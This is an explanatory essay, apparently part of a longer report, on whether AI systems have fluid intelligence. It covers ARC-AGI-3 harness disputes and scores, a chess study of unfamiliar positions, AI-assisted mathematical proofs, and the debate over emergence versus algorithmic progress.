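GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. The dispute that led to this began in July, when OpenAI's staff wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play simple games. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report two causes in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its moves and the short notes with them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Since each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, the model could see at most about forty boards.

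OpenAI let its model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's own ranking, which lists the model at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, uses the 55 "semi-private" games on which the foundation tests commercial models. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, therefore relies on comparing a score on an easier set of games with a score on a harder one. OpenAI showed that the harness had lowered its model's score, but not that the model was better than Anthropic's.

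ARC Prize had good reason to be strict about harnesses. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but stayed at 0% on an unrelated one. Much of the skill behind such a result may come from the people who wrote the harness. In his answer to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and their cost.

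The foundation now publishes both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter uses the developer's settings for keeping reasoning and summarising old material. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* with the Standard scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, which come from the foundation's December 4 announcement.

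| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Another version of Google's model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 99.1% in ARC Prize's results. The foundation's table gives only one score per model. The higher figure for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, because its Standard score is 81.2%.

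TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different conditions. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still an eightfold increase.

TNW also points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter when ARC Prize turned its reasoning off. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% without reasoning and 62.7% with maximum reasoning. Most of the difference between the two scores without reasoning probably comes from a better record of past moves in the Provider Adapter, because a model with its reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to keep.

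The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of short-run fluid intelligence. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, whereas a model in the Standard harness has to rely on written notes, much like the amnesiac described earlier. The Provider Adapter's settings also contain nothing about the games, unlike the Duke harness, and they raised scores on games that outsiders had not seen. The Standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down. That skill matters more in jobs that last for weeks, where a full record won't fit into a prompt.

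### How the models play

The replays give some idea of what changed between spring and autumn. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 recorded by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan and scored zero.

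Both models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated the game cd82 as a sand simulation or a puzzle about flooding areas with colour, and wasted moves that only make sense in those games. One would expect this from a system with a lot of crystallized intelligence and little fluid intelligence.

Finishing a level didn't always help with the next one. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept using that theory and never recovered.

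GPT-5.5 often identified the right idea and then went back to guessing. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's later findings suggest that the harness caused some of this by discarding the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh every time. Lost reasoning explains much less about Opus 4.7, because that model stuck to its mistakes.

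By July, the models' notes looked different. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game. One of its plans, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order the changes to make to mechanisms it had labelled by colour number. Other notes recorded where the controls were and what each did. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others for combat and for predicting how guards would move. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen.

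Notes like these are evidence against the view that models only match a new game to a stored one. They contain rules for objects that exist only in that game, and the model used those rules to plan moves it had not tried before. The notes are built from parts found in any programming textbook, such as coordinates, lists of steps and search programs. But people also build new theories from familiar parts, so this hardly counts against the models unless the combination was familiar too.

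With maximum reasoning and the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's staff found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. This efficiency is the strongest evidence of fluid intelligence in the series, because brute force cannot produce it.

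The comparison still favours the model in some ways. Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, and ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they made, so they had little reason to think hard before each move. The action count also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began, which Chollet's formula would include if it were relevant. The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, while a human attempt cost about $13 plus any bonus.

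### Signs of training on similar material

A high score is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence if developers trained the model on thousands of similar problems. ARC Prize found a sign of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those digits in ARC-AGI, although its prompt used only digits and mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

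The model's training data had clearly included ARC-AGI material. This could have happened unintentionally, because the public puzzles and discussions of them have been online since 2019, and any large body of web text would include some. But the foundation believes that leading models were also trained on puzzles of this kind, whether or not their developers intended it. Developers can easily arrange such training by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in the same format would be unfamiliar to it. OpenAI had openly trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Specialised training alone can produce high scores. Cognizant's researchers reached about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 test with a tiny model trained only on such puzzles.

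Models that do well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 can still do badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. A general ability to handle unfamiliar problems should have carried over better from puzzles to games. Part of the gap may come from the harness, and part from the exploration that games require and puzzles don't. Even so, a score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will do in a new format.

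ARC Prize tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. It designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and the public set is too small to be of much use for training. Developers can still build their own games in the same style. The semi-private games also pass through the developers' servers during every official test, which ARC Prize acknowledges is a small risk. Nobody has shown that a developer made use of this.

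A private test from outside the ARC-AGI series would help determine what caused the gains on ARC-AGI-3. If the models that improved most there improved much less on unfamiliar games of another kind, training on ARC-AGI-3's genre of game would be a more likely cause.

Training on similar games probably raised the scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of a rise from below 1% to nearly 100% on private games with different rules. The symbolic notes show GPT-6 Astra working out rules during play. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the end of its training data, although it would have learned a lot about the sequel from the original *Slay the Spire*. It is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to a completely different kind of problem.

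### Whether a full score would prove AGI

ARC Prize says that a system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 is not necessarily AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a narrow part of that. Each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Running a company or a research project has none of these features.

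Critics could accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. When the foundation published its human results in spring 2026, it presented them as proof that AGI had not arrived. Within months, AI had closed the gap that those results measured, and the foundation began to plan another test. ARC Prize can reply that it had said in advance, at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that a full score would not prove AGI, and that the technical report had already called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

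The reply is logically sound. If ordinary people can learn something that an AI system cannot, the system lacks some human ability, whereas success on one kind of task doesn't show that it can learn the others. But this also means that no single test in the series can show that AGI has arrived. The evidence would have to come from test designers trying hard, and repeatedly failing, to find tasks that ordinary people learn quickly and AI doesn't. The time that each version lasted is some evidence of this kind. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months.

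The foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. All three existing tests use ordinary people as the standard, and ARC-AGI-4 can keep that standard if the ideas only have to be new to the player. But most people rarely invent anything that nobody has thought of before, so requiring ideas that are new to the world would raise the standard to that of inventors and scientists. A failure would then no longer show that AI lacks something most people have.

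## Evidence from chess, mathematics and learning on the job

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 72% of chess positions with randomly placed pieces. Eight months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both results concern unfamiliar problems, and neither depends on puzzles like ARC-AGI's, which developers can train their models on. The chess test allowed the model almost no time to think, while work on the proof lasted six weeks, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

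### Chess positions that nobody has played

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on three groups of 500 positions. The first group contains familiar openings, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Outsiders can't search the models' training data, but it probably contains a lot about the first group and almost certainly none of the positions in the third.

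Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend one move without tools. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses far more than 100 is a blunder. Illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The table shows how often each model proposed an illegal move.

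| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 17% | 72% |

The figures for OpenAI's models come from moves written as start and target squares, such as e2e4. Those for Gemini and Claude, which ran at their lowest reasoning settings, come from moves in standard chess notation. The difference in notation matters little, because OpenAI's models show the same pattern in both.

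The quality of play fell too. Gemini's average loss rose from 14 in familiar openings to 207 after random moves and 729 with randomly placed pieces. Part of the increase comes from the penalty for illegal moves. But even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves, the three GPT models with little or no reasoning played no better than chance on the random positions.

Newer models improved mostly where they were already good. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in familiar openings, 11% after random moves and 6% with randomly placed pieces. The researchers see this as a sign that successive generations bring smaller and smaller gains on unfamiliar problems. But the comparison leaves out GPT-5's main addition, the ability to reason before answering. With moderate reasoning, its loss on the random positions was about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's.

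### What longer reasoning changed in chess

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar openings, 85% after random moves and 65% with randomly placed pieces. The model wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per position with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues divide each reduction by the number of tokens, which gives 22.5% per thousand tokens for familiar positions and 3.8% for randomly placed pieces. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

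This measure cannot support that conclusion. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so with 17,000 tokens even perfect play on the random positions would have scored only 5.9% per thousand tokens. A model scores lower on this measure if it thinks longer about harder problems, as a sensible player would. The researchers also point out that the loss on random positions was 16 times the loss on familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and 25 times with moderate reasoning. That ratio grew because the loss on familiar positions came close to zero. In absolute terms, reasoning reduced the loss most on the random positions.

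Random placement also left the player to move in check in 54% of positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar openings. This made the positions harder for a reason that has little to do with novelty, because a player in check must end the check, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the others, so its remaining errors were mostly failures to notice or answer a check. Even when they were not in check, all the models made more illegal moves with randomly placed pieces than after random moves, so novelty still mattered.

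The researchers argue that a person who knows the rules would play more slowly on a strange board but wouldn't break the rules more often. That seems right for a careful player at a real board, though they didn't test people on these positions. Another problem is that a length limit cut off 40% of Claude's answers on the random positions, after it had started reasoning in writing despite instructions not to. Of the answers that fit within the limit, 54% were still illegal.

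In this study, the models applied familiar rules unreliably when they had to answer at once, and much more reliably when they could reason first. The study covers no model released after February 2026, so it predates the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from below 1% to nearly 100%. How the newest models would do on the random positions, with or without reasoning, is still unknown.

Another test from the first half of 2026 supports the same conclusion. Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues asked models to compress sequences into rules and continue them, then made the sequences more complex. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, Zenil says that performance fell when problems of the same type were only slightly harder, and that some newer models did worse than older ones. He thinks the models combine pieces of what they have seen and fail when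 those pieces are not enough. He attributes AI's successes in mathematics partly to symbolic software, which follows explicit logical rules and is now connected to language models.

### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, which means that the primes are spread as evenly as they can be. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prized such problems because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. Tao said this before anyone had seen the proof, so his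 remark can serve as a standard for judging its novelty.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

The original idea came from people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the technical work. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near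 the end, and he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

Experts disagree about how much the proof adds to mathematics. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?", while the Fields medallist James Maynard thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, said after reading Alpöge's notes that he didn't think any human had been close to finding this proof, and that he expected simpler proofs to follow.

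People may have been close to a different proof. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians. They are still checking it. If it is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026, although they may not have been able to find Claude and Alpöge's proof.

Later analysis suggests that the proof meets Tao's standard. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which reveals a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, a type of curve that number theorists study for other reasons. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. Together, these constraints can force an object to be zero. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000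 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be zero.

A new connection between distant areas is less surprising from a system that has read about all of them than from a person, who can master only a few. Credit is also hard to divide, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied crucial steps within it. The proof is therefore better evidence that Claude can invent technical arguments within a given approach than that it could have found the approach alone.

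### Results with less human help

AI's contribution is clearer in other results. In August, Claude improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis itself, and that it extends mathematicians' earlier ideas. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur with even less expertise, used ChatGPT on a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős's. According to Nautilus, the model came up with the main logical breakthrough, and leading mathematicians verified it.

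In theoretical computer science, an AI extended the work of an expert, Yuen, who has described what it did. Suppose two players who share quantum entanglement can win a certain game at most 90% of the time. If they play many copies at once, their chance of winning all of them should shrink exponentially with the number of copies, roughly as 0.9 multiplied by itself does. In 2016, Yuen proved only a slower, polynomial decline. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he reports that OpenAI's proof of the exponential version starts where his paper stopped but uses further techniques to get past the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it had made little progress.

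A proof about networks from August was less original. It shows that, with some exceptions, eight loops are enough to cover every link of a network twice. Scientific American reports that the proof combined methods people had already tried and got a bit more out of them. The magazine suspects that AI companies are finding many easy problems that only had a reputation for being hard. Even OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, said his company's model "isn’t building new branches of mathematics".

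### Whether knowledge, search and checking are enough

On one reading, these results require fluid intelligence. Nobody had solved the problems before, so the models could not have memorised the solutions, and a long proof requires many decisions about situations that no textbook covers. Another reading is that a model with enormous knowledge, a great many attempts and automatic checking can get the same results without much ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

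Search gets much further when a checker can judge each step of a proof. Suppose a model finds the right next step once in 1,000 tries, and a proof needs twenty such steps. If the checker recognises each correct step, the model needs about 20,000 tries on average, which a company can easily afford. If the checker can judge only the complete proof, the model needs about 10^60 tries, which is impossible.

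Lean falls between these cases. It can confirm that a step is valid, but not that the step is useful, and most valid steps aren't. The model or a person has to choose which intermediate goals are worth proving. Alpöge did some of this for the Riemann hypothesis, but in Price's case the model seems to have found the decisive idea. Search and checking alone therefore can't explain the results. A model also needs good judgement about what to try on problems that nobody has solved.

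It remains unclear how efficient that judgement is. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but efficiency is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts failed. The results show a great deal of fluid intelligence on Cotton-Barratt's definition, which counts whatever thinking time adds, because no model could write such proofs without time to think. They could show much less on Chollet's definition, which divides by prior knowledge and experience.

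Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, both during training and afterwards. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can't check each of a wedding planner's decisions, and the planner has to learn what one family wants from a few conversations.

### Learning over days and weeks

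People still need far less experience than machines to become good at something. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17,000 times as much text as a lifelong reader takes in. Someone who plays ten board games a day for twenty years plays 73,000 games. AlphaZero played tens of millions, and even 20 million would be about 270 times as many. AlphaZero also became stronger than any person, so the ratio at equal skill would be smaller.

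AlphaZero's small network may explain part of this gap. By one rough estimate, game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain.

These ratios cover a machine's whole training, whereas an employer would care more about how fast it improves after starting work. Suppose a new programmer needs ten hours to fix her first bug in an unfamiliar codebase and four hours to fix a similar one a month later. An AI agent needs one hour for each. The agent is much more useful, but only the programmer has learned anything. A test of learning would have to give both a long series of related tasks in the same codebase and compare their performance on the first and last. It would also have to run the agent with and without its notes from earlier tasks, to show whether any improvement came from what it had learned or only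 from the later tasks being easier.

The aftermath of the Riemann proof comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because the proof was a huge, unfamiliar body of code. Root.cz reports that five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version, 99.6% shorter than the original. *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, on srednja.hr, reports that a team in Zagreb used its own AI platform to turn the code into a readable article in a few days. People working with AI can evidently find their way around an unfamiliar codebase very fast. But Lean could check every simplification, and people guided the work, so neither case shows how much an agent would learn by itself in an ordinary job.

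The six weeks that Alpöge and Claude spent on the proof raise the same difficulty. Each step built on earlier ones, so the collaboration accumulated knowledge, some of it in Alpöge's memory and much of the rest in a written record that grew to more than 250,000 pages. This suggests that written notes can support a very long project when a person keeps track of its direction, even if the model's weights never change.

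### Practice or general learning ability

Critics who doubt that Greenblatt's long-run kind of fluid intelligence is a separate ability think people manage long tasks through practice. One of these critics taught philosophy as a graduate student. His students had only written three-paragraph essays before, and they struggled with longer work that required serious reading and thought.

The other side argues that people succeed at unusually long projects because of what they learn along the way. An AI agent has the same opportunity to learn, but learns too little from each experience to make much use of it. On this view, practice and fluid intelligence are hard to separate, because someone who learns efficiently can get the missing practice on the job.

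Research on people partly supports the critic. Training in one field seldom improves performance in a distant one. Psychologists who compare human infants with chimpanzees find that the infants stand out more for how readily they copy others than for general problem solving. A new employee who seems to adapt quickly may mostly be copying colleagues. Still, copying a skill after two or three demonstrations is itself very efficient learning, of a kind that current AI lacks over long periods.

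Reinforcement learning might make up for some of this inefficiency. If an AI system could turn a new job into thousands of automatically scored practice tasks, it could train on those and need few real examples. In-context learning might also become more efficient, because models acquire it during training and it need not be as inefficient as the training itself. To settle the dispute, researchers could train agents on month-long projects in several fields and then test them on one in a new field. If practice with long tasks is what matters, the agents should improve in the new field almost as much as in the fields they trained on. If they improve only in familiar fields, they more likely lack general learning ability.

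The chess and mathematics results can't answer this question. The chess study measures how reliably a model applies known rules to unfamiliar arrangements with little or moderate time to think. The proofs show how well a model can construct new arguments when it has almost unlimited attempts and a reliable checker. Long-run sample efficiency matters most in a new job, but it is the component with the least direct evidence. The training figures suggest that it is also where machines are furthest behind people.

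## How emergence differs from algorithmic innovation

If language models one day learn a new job as quickly as people do, the cause might be larger training runs or a new way of learning. It would be hard to tell which, because developers improve their methods and buy more computing power at the same time.

### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and add that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached about 13 billion weights. Scores then rose sharply, although nobody had programmed arithmetic into the model.

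Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. They found mostly smooth improvement after replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. If we measure only completed tasks, the ability seems to appear almost from nothing, even though accuracy per step rises gradually. A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model of size s whose underlying score, a log s + b, rises smoothly with size. The test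 result is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some might be real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers in two multiple-choice exams. This measure is continuous, yet it began to climb only once the pretraining loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add, changing only the random seed. The models' errors still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure, so some models had evidently learned to add and others hadn't.

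### Sudden and undesigned

Most of that dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly, but for fluid intelligence it matters more whether anyone has to design them. An ability can improve gradually without anyone designing it. In the 50-step task, for example, more training might raise the accuracy of each step a little at a time. If developers instead connect a model to a calculator, its arithmetic becomes nearly perfect in a day, but this sudden improvement isn't emergence because the developers designed it.

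A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that human-level fluid intelligence needs new algorithms. It would make the ability easier to forecast, because early progress would be visible.

Some researchers think that many emergent abilities are really one ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some of them break down into memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is working out a task from examples in the prompt. If so, there are fewer distinct emergent abilities than there seem to be, but in-context learning is itself an early candidate for fluid intelligence.

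### From tuning to a new paradigm

Algorithmic innovations, or changes in how a system is built or learns, range from small adjustments to a different kind of machine.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Tuning | Adjusting how far each training step moves the weights |
| Rebalancing | Spending the same computing power on a smaller model and more text, as Google DeepMind did with its model Chinchilla |
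| New architecture | Replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer that language models now use |
| New training stage | Adding RLVR after pretraining |
| New paradigm | A system that keeps changing its weights as it works |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) distinguishes several effects of better algorithms, including reaching a known result with fewer resources and widening the range of problems that computers can solve. Tuning and rebalancing mostly save resources. People who expect fluid intelligence to need new algorithms are usually thinking of algorithms that widen the range of solvable problems, and of changes near the bottom of the table.

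### Effective compute

Researchers often put hardware and algorithms on one scale, called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

If a new method reaches a given level of performance with a sixth of the computing power, a training run of 10^25 operations is equivalent to 6 × 10^25 operations with the old method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency grows twofold to sixfold. At the upper end, the two together would increase effective compute thirtyfold a year.

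Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Next they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences show what compute adds by itself. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 on average. Among leading models, capability also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what compute could explain, and the researchers credited this to better algorithms and data:

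yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. Across the three generations and their margins of error, the estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

Ho and colleagues also assume that an improvement multiplies the efficiency of small and large training runs equally, but they lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) contradicts that assumption, estimating that the switch to transformers and the rebalancing that produced Chinchilla brought much larger gains at large scale. Companies using the most computing power have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models have gained far less. So there isn't one rate of algorithmic progress, and any figure depends on the model size and older method the researcher picks for comparison.

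Figures from inside the companies also point to algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to AP, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

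### What a multiplier leaves out

An efficiency multiplier applies only if the old method would reach the same level with enough computing power. People disagree about whether it would for fluid intelligence.

Quick and Steady, the two learners from the board-game example, show that the multiplier can depend heavily on the score used for the comparison. Here Quick, who levels off just below 70, stands for the old method and Steady for the new one. To score 69, Quick needs 690 games and Steady about 591, a multiplier of 1.2. To score 69.9, Quick needs 6,990 games and Steady about 626, a multiplier of 11. Quick can never score 75, so there is no multiplier at that level.

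A multiplier that grows with scale, like the one Gundlach and colleagues found, might mean that the old method was close to its ceiling, but it can also occur when the old method has no ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes scale-dependent progress as a change in the exponent that links compute to performance. Suppose errors shrink in proportion to 1/C^0.05 under the old method and 1/C^0.1 under the new one, where C is compute. The old method then needs C² to match the new one's performance with C. It can always catch up in principle, but the compute required soon becomes impractically large.

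Both sides can therefore accept that efficiency improves sixfold a year. They disagree about whether scaling the old methods would eventually have produced all the same abilities. Benchmarks of finished models can't settle this, because nobody trains the old method with a thousand times the compute for comparison.

### A test that holds the method fixed

A better test is to hold the method fixed, add compute and data, and see whether the ability appears. If it does, the ability emerged from scale. If performance levels off below the target, the method has to change. If performance is still rising when the money runs out, the test is inconclusive, although a method that needs more computing power than the world can build is useless in practice.

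Something close to this test has already happened with Word in Context, a benchmark in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, with about eight times as much computing power, and PaLM beat chance. Wei and colleagues point out that scale was enough, even though experts had blamed the design. The result shows that failure at one scale is weak evidence that a larger model will fail, but Word in Context is too narrow a test to show that scale will be enough for learning a job over several months.

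OpenAI's record of its own models is broader but less controlled. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki tracks the pretraining loss from GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, to a model at about 0.76 that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki says it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The mathematical ability is emergent in the sense that nobody designed it directly. But OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, so the method changed along with the scale. The record therefore can't show that GPT-3.5's methods would have produced the same result.

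Du and colleagues' definition of emergence has the same problem. They call an ability emergent if it is missing in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Loss may predict abilities better than size does, but the definition doesn't distinguish between loss lowered by more computing power and loss lowered by a better algorithm.

### Reasoning, memory and synthetic data

Reasoning models are the hardest case. Anthropic compared OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

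| Model | Reasons at length first | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining raised the score by 10 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning raised it by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. The evaluation settings differed between models, as Radar Digital notes, but probably not enough to change which gain was larger. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what happens after pretraining.

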